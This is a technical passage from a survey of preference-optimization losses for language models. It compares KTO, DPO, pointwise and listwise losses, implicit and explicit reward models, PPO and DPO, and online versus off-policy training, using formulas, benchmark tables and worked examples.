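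Ethayarajh and colleagues present a related theorem as an advantage of KTO. They show that if a majority prefers A to B but the reference model strongly favours B, DPO's optimal policy may still choose B more often than A, whereas a KTO update makes A more likely relative to B. But the theorem compares DPO's optimal policy with the direction of a KTO update. DPO's optimal policy also makes A more likely relative to B than the reference model does, but only by a finite margin.

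Real feedback can contain many more good responses than bad ones, or the reverse. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the constants so that the total weight of the good responses is still 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With one good response for every ten bad ones and $\lambda_U=1$, $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more, they suggest giving the bad responses more total weight than the good ones.

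### Losses that take a pair apart

NCA (noise contrastive alignment), APO-Zero (a version of anchored preference optimization) and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) train on the same pairs as DPO, but their losses contain no margin. In the table below, $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and $o_w$ and $o_l$ are their log-odds, the score that ORPO uses. The table omits ASFT's supervised term.

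| Method | Loss on one pair |
|---|---|
| APO-Zero | $-\sigma(s_w)+\sigma(s_l)$ |
| NCA | $-\log\sigma(s_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-s_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-s_l)$ |
| ASFT | $-\log\sigma(o_w)-\log\sigma(-o_l)$ |
| Cal-DPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\tfrac{s_w-s_l}{\beta}\big)+\tfrac{1}{\beta^2}\big[(s_w-\tfrac12)^2+(s_l+\tfrac12)^2\big]$ |

APO-Zero is equivalent to KTO on paired data with $z_0=0$ and both constants set to 1. KTO's losses on the two halves of a pair then add up to $1-\sigma(s_w)+\sigma(s_l)$, which is APO-Zero's loss plus 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting $z_0$ to zero when the reference model has already trained on the good responses.

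NCA pushes the chosen score $s_w$ toward about 0.69, where $\sigma(s_w)=2/3$ and the loss terms in $s_w$ balance, and it always lowers the rejected score. ASFT reduces to $-\log p_w-\log(1-p_l)$, the standard loss for classifying examples as positive or negative, where $p$ is the response's probability averaged over its length, as in ORPO.

Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO) responds to a weakness of pairwise losses, which can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, therefore added a target for each score, ½ for the chosen response and −½ for the rejected one. A little algebra shows how much of this addition is really pointwise:

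$$(s_w-\tfrac12)^2+(s_l+\tfrac12)^2=\tfrac12\,(s_w-s_l-1)^2+\tfrac12\,(s_w+s_l)^2$$

The first term on the right is half the IPO loss given in the GPO table. Cal-DPO's loss therefore combines a logistic loss on the margin, a squared loss on the margin, and a penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero. Only this penalty separates Cal-DPO from the pairwise family.

### Losses for rankings

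The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three responses ranked A, B, C, the probability of the ranking is

$$p(A\succ B\succ C)=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}}\cdot\frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_B}+e^{s_C}}$$

and the loss is minus its logarithm. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry and the loss to DPO's.

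If the scores are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, the first factor is 0.44 and the second is 0.57, so the probability is 0.25 and the loss is 1.38. At the start of training all scores are zero, so each of the six possible rankings has probability 1/6 and the loss is 1.79.

Breaking the ranking into three pairs and adding up their DPO losses gives a different update. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes each score up (positive) or down (negative).

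| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | +0.56 | +0.10 | −0.67 |
| DPO on all three pairs | +0.78 | 0 | −0.78 |

In the pairwise version, B's loss to A and its win over C cancel exactly because the two margins are equal. Plackett-Luce pushes B up slightly.

LiPO (listwise preference optimization), which Liu, Qin and colleagues introduced, borrows losses from search engines, where the top of a list matters most. Its main version, LiPO-λ, keeps DPO's logistic loss for every pair but weights the pairs:

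$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\,\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big),\qquad \Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the quality label of response $i$, and $\tau_i$ is its current rank by score, with 1 at the top. The base of the logarithm only rescales the loss. A pair gets a high weight if its labels differ a lot and swapping the two responses would change the top of the list.

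With labels of 1, 0.5 and 0 and the same scores as before, the weights are 0.50 for the pair A and C, 0.22 for A and B, and 0.05 for B and C. The loss is about 0.37. Misordering the best and worst responses therefore counts about nine times as much as misordering the lower two. LiPO-λ also uses the size of the quality gap, which a ranking alone doesn't contain.

The complex-feedback survey suggests that rankings may make training more sample-efficient and its results more consistent. A fair test would use the same ranked dataset and the same score to train once with a listwise loss and once with a pairwise loss on all the pairs in the rankings. Otherwise, a benefit of having more responses per prompt could be mistaken for a benefit of the listwise loss. The survey notes that few public datasets keep full rankings. The best controlled comparison of pairwise and pointwise losses does not include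 rankings.

### Eight methods under one protocol

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares four pairwise methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four that it classes as pointwise (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). All eight methods used the same preference pairs for training, so the comparison varied the form of the loss while keeping the format of the data fixed.

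ORPO and ASFT normally combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage and have no $\beta$. To remove these differences before comparing methods, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised part into a separate first stage, which every method shared, and added a $\beta$ that multiplies the log-odds. In a preliminary experiment, separating the stages raised ORPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1% and ASFT's from 14.5% to 16.4%. On a summarization task, tuning $\beta$ improved ASFT by 43 percentage points, so a comparison at default settings would have made ASFT look far worse than it is.

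In the main experiments, each base model was fine-tuned on about 208,000 conversations from UltraChat and then trained on about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Each method was tried with at least six values of $\beta$ and usually three or four learning rates, and its best result was reported. The study used about 651 GPU-days.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval 2 and on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts where a language model also judges the responses. It also gives results for summaries by Llama 3.2 3B and the average score of Qwen 2.5 14B on six mathematics tests. All values are percentages.

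| Method | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | ArenaHard, 8B | Summaries, 3B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8 | 19.0 | 91.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2 | 19.1 | 91.4 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7 | 21.5 | 91.6 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.3 | 20.9 | 90.2 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2 | 17.3 | 92.6 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2 | 15.1 | 91.8 | 30.8 |
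| Cal-DPO | Mixed | 23.2 | 15.2 | 91.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8 | 13.5 | 87.2 | 30.8 |

On the 8B model, every pairwise method beat every other method on both benchmarks. The order was the same on Mistral 7B, although some gaps were small. SimPO led Cal-DPO by only 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, but by 9.6 points (22.3% to 12.7%) on ArenaHard. On the summaries, APO-Zero came first and most methods were nearly level. On general instructions, the 3B model's results were mixed, and all eight methods had AlpacaEval 2 win rates between 10.3% and 11.4%.

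Individual comparisons are less certain than the overall pattern. On ArenaHard, DPO led APO-Zero by 1.7 points, but each score's 95% confidence interval extends nearly two points either way. The tuning range may also have favoured one group. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best on the 8B model at the lowest learning rate tested, so a lower one might have helped them, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest. The pairwise methods still led on AlpacaEval 2 when each method's three best settings were averaged. The weakest of them scored 25.7%, against 22.8% for the strongest of the other four methods.

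### How much the permutation test proves

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the grouping could have arisen by chance. There are 70 ways to split eight methods into a first and a second group of four. For each split, they calculated how far the first group's average exceeded the second's. The p-value is the share of splits with a difference at least as large as that of the actual grouping.

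If the four pairwise methods are the four best, no other division gives as large a difference, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. This is the lowest value the test can give.

| Benchmark | 3B: difference in points | 3B: p | 8B: difference in points | 8B: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 0.49 | 0.057 | 5.13 | 0.014 |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 1.51 | 0.014 | 7.36 | 0.014 |
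| ArenaHard | 1.40 | 0.014 | 4.85 | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench (scored from 1 to 10) | 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

The same trained models produced all four results for the 8B model, so the results are not independent confirmations. The test also can't identify the cause of the difference, because any other property that divided the eight methods in the same way would give the same p-value.

Matched pairs of losses provide better evidence about the cause. ORPO and ASFT, in the versions compared here, use the same score and the same logistic function, but ORPO applies the function to the difference between the scores and ASFT applies it to each score separately. ORPO scored 20.9% on ArenaHard and ASFT scored 13.5%. Gorbatovski and colleagues built two more such pairs for the mathematics tests, one using the score from AlphaPO, a generalization of SimPO, and the other using the forward-KL score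 from f-DPO.

| Score | Qwen 7B, pairwise | Qwen 7B, pointwise | Qwen 14B, pairwise | Qwen 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO, ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version scored higher in all six comparisons, by less than a point on the smaller model and by 0.9 to 2.4 points on the larger one. These tests have checkable answers, so a judge's taste can't explain the difference.

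Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the form of the loss matters most and the type of score is secondary. This is a fair reading of the results for the original eight methods, where DPO's log-ratio and ORPO's log-odds gave the same 32.8% on mathematics and neither type of score was consistently better. But the forward-KL results count against a general rule. The pairwise forward-KL loss differs from DPO only in the score, yet it does 4.4 points worse on the 14B model, a larger difference than any change from pairwise to pointwise makes in the table. The forward-KL search tried fewer learning rates, which may explain a little of this gap. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that choosing between the popular scores matters less than choosing between pairwise and pointwise losses.

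### Why scoring responses separately might hurt

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to how each loss affects the sum of the two scores. For example, the chosen response might score 2 and the rejected one 1.

| Loss | Slope for chosen score | Slope for rejected score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | −0.27 | +0.27 | 0 |
| Pointwise logistic (ASFT's form) | −0.12 | +0.73 | +0.61 |

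Training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss. DPO pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down equally, so shifting both by the same amount doesn't change its loss. The pointwise loss pushes the rejected score down much harder than it pushes the chosen score up. Lowering both scores by the same amount would therefore reduce the pointwise loss, even though the chosen response already scores higher and the margin would stay the same.

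Responses to some prompts score higher on average than responses to others, which Gorbatovski and colleagues call prompt bias. A pointwise loss trains the model to remove this bias, and they hypothesize that doing so takes up capacity the model could otherwise use to fix pairs it still orders wrongly. A very capable model has enough capacity for both, while a very weak one can do neither well, so the gap should appear only at intermediate difficulty.

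They tested the idea on small artificial networks that learned to rank pairs of numbers. When the data contained no prompt bias, all the losses were equally accurate. They then added the same amount to both responses for half of the prompts. With one hidden unit, the losses still performed about equally. With three, the pairwise losses were more accurate, but the difference disappeared with more than four. The pointwise losses removed more of the bias, as the hypothesis predicts. In the language models, pairwise training led to higher prompt bias on the 8B model, but the 3B results were again mixed.

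The toy experiment makes the mechanism plausible, but the theory does not predict results for language models well. Gorbatovski and colleagues interpret summarization as easy for the 3B model, general instructions as too hard for it, and the same instructions as intermediate for the 8B model, but they have no measure of difficulty independent of the results. With Qwen, the methods performed similarly at 7B and differed at 14B, and a practitioner could not have predicted from the theory that 14B was the intermediate size.

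The sum of the slopes classifies losses more sharply than the number of responses does. Plackett-Luce and LiPO-λ depend only on differences between scores, so their slopes also add up to zero, which groups these listwise losses with pairwise ones. In the three-response example, Plackett-Luce's pushes of +0.56, +0.10 and −0.67 cancel, apart from rounding. GRPO's loss has a separate term for each response, but the coefficients in a group also cancel. If the answers are equally long and clipping has no effect, GRPO is also unaffected by a common shift in the scores.

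It is unclear whether this makes GRPO or online DPO behave like offline pairwise training. Gorbatovski and colleagues studied only fixed datasets of pairs and warn that their conclusions may not apply to online training. Their results on general instructions also depend on language models as judges. Their mathematics tests avoid this problem but cover only one family of models.

### KTO without the pairs

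The eight methods don't include KTO. Its closest relative among them, APO-Zero, trailed DPO on the 8B model and on mathematics. Ethayarajh and colleagues found the opposite on school mathematics, where KTO without its reference point scored 49.5% and DPO 40.0%. This altered KTO has the same loss as APO-Zero when its data are split pairs. On the same problems, Gorbatovski and colleagues' 14B model scored 87.2% with APO-Zero and 87.3% with DPO. Tuning may account for much of the disagreement. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained every method at DPO's default learning rate unless they stated otherwise, while Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method. The two studies also used different models and data.

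Someone who has only unpaired labels needs to know whether KTO works without pairs more than how it compares with DPO. In one of two tests of this, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good responses before training Llama-7B, which left most of the bad responses unpaired. They raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still did better than DPO trained on the complete pairs, according to GPT-4's judgements.

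The second test used only one response per prompt. On UltraFeedback this halved the data, and KTO's score on school mathematics fell only from 53.5% to 50.0%. On OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations, it removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 then preferred the KTO model's outputs to the dataset's own target responses 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The 90% confidence intervals extend almost four points either way, so KTO's lead over DPO in this test may be due to chance.

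These experiments show that KTO doesn't need both responses from a pair, but its inventors ran them, and the labels came from preference datasets rather than from people rating single responses. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks could give different results, because people may apply different standards when they see only one answer, and those who click may not be typical users.

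## Sorting by reward: with and without a reward model

KTO appears on many lists of methods that need no reward model. *iREPO* (2024), for example, groups it with IPO, SLiC-HF and SPPO as methods that learn from human preferences without an explicit reward model. But SPPO gets its win rates from a trained preference model, which serves much the same purpose as a reward model. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) call DPO and RRHF "reward-free", although RRHF needs a reward model to rank its responses.

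"Reward-free" has at least three meanings:

- No separate reward model takes part in training the policy.
- No reward appears in the derivation of the loss.
- No reward model plays any role, even in labelling the data.

| Method | Reward model during policy training | Reward in the derivation | Reward model anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DPO on human labels | No | Yes | No |
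| DPO on stored pairs ranked by a reward model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Online DPO, reward model as judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Online DPO, general-purpose language model as judge | Only if the judge counts | Yes | Only if the judge counts |
| KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | No | Yes, since its score is the same log-ratio as DPO's | No |
| GRPO with a program that checks answers | No | Yes | No |

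DPO on stored pairs runs the same training code whether or not a reward model ranked the pairs. But if a reward model ranked them and it overrates long answers, the policy learns that bias from the labels. GRPO with a checker has an explicit reward but no reward model, so calling it "reward-free" would be misleading.

### The implicit reward as a ranker

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as fitting an implicit reward model. The implicit reward is the DPO score, so anyone with a DPO-trained policy and its reference model can use them to rank responses. This ranking would match that of a separate reward model given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but with real data the two often disagree.

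*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared explicit and implicit reward models using the same base model, preference pairs and logistic loss. They differed only in how they computed the reward. An explicit reward model reads the whole response, represents it internally as a long list of numbers, and takes a weighted sum of those numbers from the network's final representation. An implicit one adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens.

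Suppose the training pairs prefer "Yes" to "No", and the test is whether the model prefers "Sure" to "Nope". The last layer of a language model has a separate set of weights for each token. If the internal representations stay fixed, training on "Yes" and "No" changes only the weights for those two tokens. The log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" then shift by the same amount, so their implicit rewards remain equal. An explicit reward model applies one set of weights to every response, so it can rank "Sure" above "Nope" if its representation of "Sure" resembles that of "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove this difference for one-token responses and fixed representations, where the implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50% however long it trains.

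With longer responses, the implicit reward can even change in the wrong direction. Raising one token's probability lowers that of its alternatives, which are often the tokens a paraphrase would use.

Razin and colleagues tested this with four small models and prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, labelled as chosen, and four that disagree, labelled as rejected. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%, far below chance.

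The experiment with eight stock responses is an extreme case. The larger experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on either general conversations (UltraFeedback) or mathematics (RewardMATH). The table gives average ranking accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
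| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Conversations and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards rely more on superficial wording than explicit ones do. The transfer from one mathematics set to another strongly supports this, if the two sets differ mainly in wording. The UltraFeedback results are less clear. Paraphrasing and translation lowered the explicit models' scores by 8.7 points and the implicit models' by only 4.4, so the implicit models were worse throughout but not visibly more fragile. Razin and colleagues argue that even held-out responses count as a change of wording. After training on conversations, the implicit models also scored about ten points higher than the explicit ones on mathematics and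 code, which the theory doesn't explain.

### Dropping the implicit reward

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that the implicit reward is the wrong starting point. They aim for a policy whose probabilities match people's preferences directly. If 75% of judges prefer one response to another, the policy should generate the preferred response three times as often as the other.

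DPO, IPO and related losses have been criticized on two grounds. The first criticism is that when the reference model already matches preferences on some prompts but not others, these losses can't improve the model on the second group without making it worse on the first, because they push the margin away from zero even where the reference model is ideal. The second is that as regularization becomes very weak, DPO and IPO converge to always giving the most preferred response instead of matching the preferences.

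One version of their method, EXPO, minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term fits the preferences, and the second trains the policy to imitate responses from the reference model, with strength $\lambda$. If the reference model is already ideal on a prompt, the same policy minimizes both terms, so training does not change the policy on that prompt.

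The first term of EXPO's loss can be rewritten as $-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$, which is DPO's loss with $\beta=1$ and no reference model. EXPO is derived without an implicit reward, but the policy's log-probability can be read as one in this term.

The other version of EXPO is a regression that pulls the chosen response's share of the pair's total probability towards a weighted average of the reference model's share and 100%. In the worked example for DPO, the log-probabilities were −40 and −45 under the policy and −42 and −44 under the reference model, so the chosen response's share is 99.3% under the policy and 88.1% under the reference model. With equal weights, the target is 94.0%, so EXPO would narrow the gap between the two responses, while DPO would widen it.

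In a toy problem with three responses and target probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, EXPO with very weak regularization came close to the target. DPO, IPO and a variant of f-DPO put all the probability on the first response. Someone who wants the best answer may prefer a policy that always gives it, and Hu and colleagues accept that the choice depends on the application.

They also trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the chosen responses in the dataset, and both versions of EXPO won more often than DPO and IPO. The losses differ in several ways, so the result doesn't show that removing the reward from the derivation caused the improvement.

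### PPO against DPO

In 2024, the debate about reward models mostly concerned whether PPO was better than DPO. Xu and colleagues tested both on tasks from dialogue to programming and report that PPO did better on all of them. Their best-known result is from CodeContest, a set of competition programming problems, where a 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of the problems with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts. The earlier record of 16.4% belonged to AlphaCode, a different system with 41 billion parameters, so the gap between the two results doesn't show how PPO compares with DPO.

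Xu and colleagues also argue that every policy PPO can find minimizes DPO's loss, but that DPO can find others. In their example, the reference model gives two responses 50% each and never gives a third. The data contain one pair, which prefers the first response to the second. PPO's policy always gives the first, because the KL penalty rules out the third. A policy can minimize DPO's loss just by never giving the second response, so one that gives the first 10% of the time and the third 90% is also optimal.

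They then trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where the stored pairs left out many responses. DPO raised the probability of one missing response from 0.11 to 0.23. The separate reward model made the same kind of mistake by scoring missing responses too highly, but PPO still avoided them because it applied its KL penalty to responses that the policy itself generated.

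*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods on a wide range of datasets and tests, and varied PPO's reward model and training prompts. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) say in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that this comparison shows PPO can beat DPO when the reward model is good.

PPO is in the bottom right cell of the table and ordinary DPO is in the top left, so comparing them changes two axes at once.

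| | Stored responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original judges label the training pairs | DPO on human labels | Online DPO with new human labels |
| A reward model stands between the judges and the policy | DPO on stored pairs ranked by a reward model | RLHF with PPO, or online DPO with a reward model as judge |

The loss changes as well. Xu and colleagues also found that PPO needed large batches, a slowly updated reference model and normalized advantages (the differences between the rewards and the value model's predictions) to perform best, all of which are separate from the choice to use a reward model.

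### How a reward model can help without adding information

A reward model trained on the same pairs as DPO has no information about the judges beyond what those pairs contain, and using it to label new responses adds no human judgements. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF should then do better than DPO.

Under ideal conditions, RLHF and DPO provably end with the same policy, however many preference pairs there are. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward, and training finds the exact optimum of every objective. Both methods then fit the same labels with the same set of functions, so they find the same reward. RLHF then optimizes a policy for that reward and, provided the policy class contains the optimum, reaches the same policy that DPO learns directly.

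Swamy and colleagues found a 10 to 12 point gap in win rate between online and offline DPO on summarization, and the gap stayed about the same when they reduced the data. They used the same starting model, preference data and hyperparameters for both methods, and built the reward model from the same network as the policy.

One explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Training tends to find a simple reward model, and policy optimization then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO has to search among all policies. On this account, the reward model helps by narrowing the search, even though it adds no information.

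DPO's implicit reward isn't as simple as the reward model's, even though both correspond to the same policy, because DPO learns it through the policy. A reward model only has to score a finished response, whereas a policy's probabilities have to reflect, at every token, how good the possible continuations are. Computing those token-level values from a simple reward is the hard part of reinforcement learning, and DPO has to learn the result directly from the preference pairs.

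Swamy and colleagues tested the explanation in several ways:

- A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at selecting summaries as one of the same size, which suggests that judging is indeed easy.
- With summaries of only two words, where writing is hardly harder than judging, online training added about one point at most to the win rate of an offline DPO policy.
- They replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. A judge then has to know the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO brought a little.

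Coverage could also explain why the prediction held in the two-word test. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so stored pairs cover the possibilities better and fresh responses add less.

Razin and colleagues dispute the explanation that implicit reward models rank badly because they must also learn to generate. If it were right, these models should fail wherever generating is much harder than checking. The team tested this by training Pythia-1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for the explicit one, although its policy never generated a correct route.

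This is possible because, as they also prove, a policy can rank every correct response above every wrong one by a margin of $\delta$ without making correct responses more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as probable as before. At $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=1$, that factor is about 22,000, so a response that started with a probability of one in a trillion would still have a negligible one. The result counts against a general claim that poor generation causes poor ranking. It does not settle whether DPO needs more data than a reward model on ordinary text.

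### When the reward model or the policy is too weak

Swamy and colleagues' equivalence fails if one of the models can't represent what it should learn. Shi and colleagues call this misspecification and analyze each case. They assume unlimited data, exact optimization and Bradley-Terry preferences, and they measure success by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | It can't |
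|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| It can't | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

The result in the top right cell arises because RLHF optimizes a wrong reward, which DPO never uses. An example helps explain the bottom left cell. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 3, 0 and −3, the reference model gives them equal probability, and $\beta=1$. Suppose also that the policy can take only one of two forms.

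| Policy | Probabilities | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95%, 2.5%, 2.5% | 2.78 | 1.91 |
| B | 60%, 38%, 2% | 1.74 | 1.39 |

RLHF with the true reward selects policy A, while DPO trained on pairs from the reference model selects policy B. Policy A doesn't distinguish the second response from the third, and DPO weights that pair as heavily as the others, even though A would almost never produce either response.

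Fresh pairs would solve this problem, because a policy that rarely gives the last two responses would rarely produce that pair. But Shi and colleagues construct another case in which online DPO does worse than RLHF, even with a specially designed sampling method and new labels from the true preferences. When both models are too weak but can represent the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both. Online DPO's advantage in that case comes from the new labels it gets from the true preferences rather than from its loss, since RLHF relies on its old reward model.

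Shi and colleagues also study limited data. In their example, responses have two tokens and $d$ features, only $k$ of which affect the reward. Training a reward model can take advantage of $k$ being small, but DPO can't, because its token-by-token values mix the reward with the reference model's probabilities. With $n$ preference pairs, DPO's squared error shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, and the reward model's in proportion to $k\log d/n$. For a million pairs and 1,000 features, 10 of which affect the reward, the errors are 0.001 and 0.00007, ignoring constants.

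Achieving the smaller figure requires searching every possible set of relevant features, which is impractical. For a practical method, the guarantee is $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, or about 0.008, which is worse than DPO's figure. The practical method may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem proves an advantage only for the exhaustive search.

Shi and colleagues use their scheme to explain earlier experiments. They attribute PPO's success in Xu and colleagues' study to a perfect reward signal, and DPO's advantage over PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' study to a weak reward model based on GPT-2-large. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results were known, and none of the earlier studies measured what its models could represent.

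### What the axis predicts when sampling is fixed

Swamy and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the reward model. They generated pairs of responses with the supervised fine-tuned model, had GPT-4o label them, and trained one policy on those labels with DPO. They trained another policy on pairs from the same supervised model, but a reward model fitted to GPT-4o's labels chose the winners. The two policies did about equally well. The win rate rose only when the reward model labelled new responses from the DPO-trained policy.

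The kind of reward still matters when selecting among finished responses. In another test, Swamy and colleagues generated several summaries per prompt and kept the one that a given reward ranked highest. A separate reward model gave the best selections, followed by an implicit reward with no reference model and then DPO's implicit reward. This order matched the rewards' accuracy on held-out pairs, and the match became clearer as the number of summaries grew. All three rewards ranked samples from the same policies, so fresh sampling can't explain the difference.

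Shi and colleagues held sampling fixed differently, by comparing RLHF with online DPO, both of which train on new responses. They used GPT-2-large, with 774 million parameters, and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer.

| Policy | Reward model | Better method |
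|---|---|---|
| Weakened | True reward | RLHF |
| Full | Weakened | Online DPO |
| Weakened | Weakened | Online DPO |

Theory predicts that RLHF and online DPO give equal results at the optimum with the full policy and the true reward. But RLHF gained a clear advantage as Shi and colleagues scaled up the rewards, because online DPO's loss approximates the RLHF objective well only when rewards are small. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, an explicit reward model ranked responses better than DPO's implicit reward when pairs were scarce. These experiments all used one small, old model, with three runs per setting.

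When sampling is held constant, which method performs better depends on whether the separate reward model is more accurate than the implicit reward on responses the policy generates. The label "with a reward model" therefore doesn't predict the result. A team can compare the two rewards before training by collecting human judgements on a few hundred pairs of the policy's responses and checking how many pairs each reward ranks correctly.

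A team without a separate reward model can also use the implicit reward. When Swamy and colleagues used DPO's implicit reward to select among a DPO policy's summaries, the win rate rose, though by less than with a separate reward model.

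## Defining online, offline, on-policy and off-policy

Comparing methods with sampling held fixed requires exact terms for where the training responses came from. Papers use two pairs, online/offline and on-policy/off-policy, and some treat the pairs as synonyms. A run is online if a model generates new responses during training and a judge (a person, a program or another model) assesses them. It is offline if the dataset is complete before training starts. A run is on-policy if the current policy generated the responses it learns from, and off-policy if another model or an earlier version of the policy generated them.

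Three questions are enough to apply both pairs to any run:

- Which model produced the responses?
- How many updates has the policy had since then?
- When did the judge assess them?

| Run | Source of the responses | Updates since then | Time of judgement | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a public dataset | Usually other models | Not applicable | Before training | Offline, off-policy |
| DPO on pairs sampled once from the starting model | Starting model | 0 at first, then one more after each update | Before training | Offline, on-policy for the first update only |
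| Iterative DPO | Policy at the start of the round | From 0 to almost the length of the round | Between rounds | Online overall, but each round is a small offline run |
| Online DPO | Current policy | 0 | At once | Online, on-policy |
| PPO with four updates per batch | Policy before the first of the four | 0 to 3 | Before the first of the four | Online, nearly on-policy |
| GRPO with delayed sampling | A slightly older policy | 1 or more, up to a set limit | Soon after sampling | Online, off-policy |

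The last row describes a way to keep the machines that generate text from standing idle while the policy updates. In the simple method described in the technical report *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the starting model writes the first batch, then writes the second while the trainer computes an update from the first. The policy has therefore already changed once when it learns from the second batch. *DORA* (2026) applies the same idea to GRPO and sets a maximum gap between the version of the policy that wrote a response and the version that learns from it. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposes separating generation from training in this way for RLHF, and *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes that work as "online-but-off-policy".

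An offline run can also be nearly on-policy. Suppose a team samples 3,200 pairs from the starting model, has people judge them, and trains on each pair once in batches of 64. That takes 50 updates, so no response is more than 49 updates old when it is used. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a "semi-online" DPO that updated the generator with the policy's latest parameters every 100 updates, so some of its responses were 99 updates old. At the same learning rate, the offline run would probably stay closer to on-policy than the semi-online one.

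### Conflicting definitions

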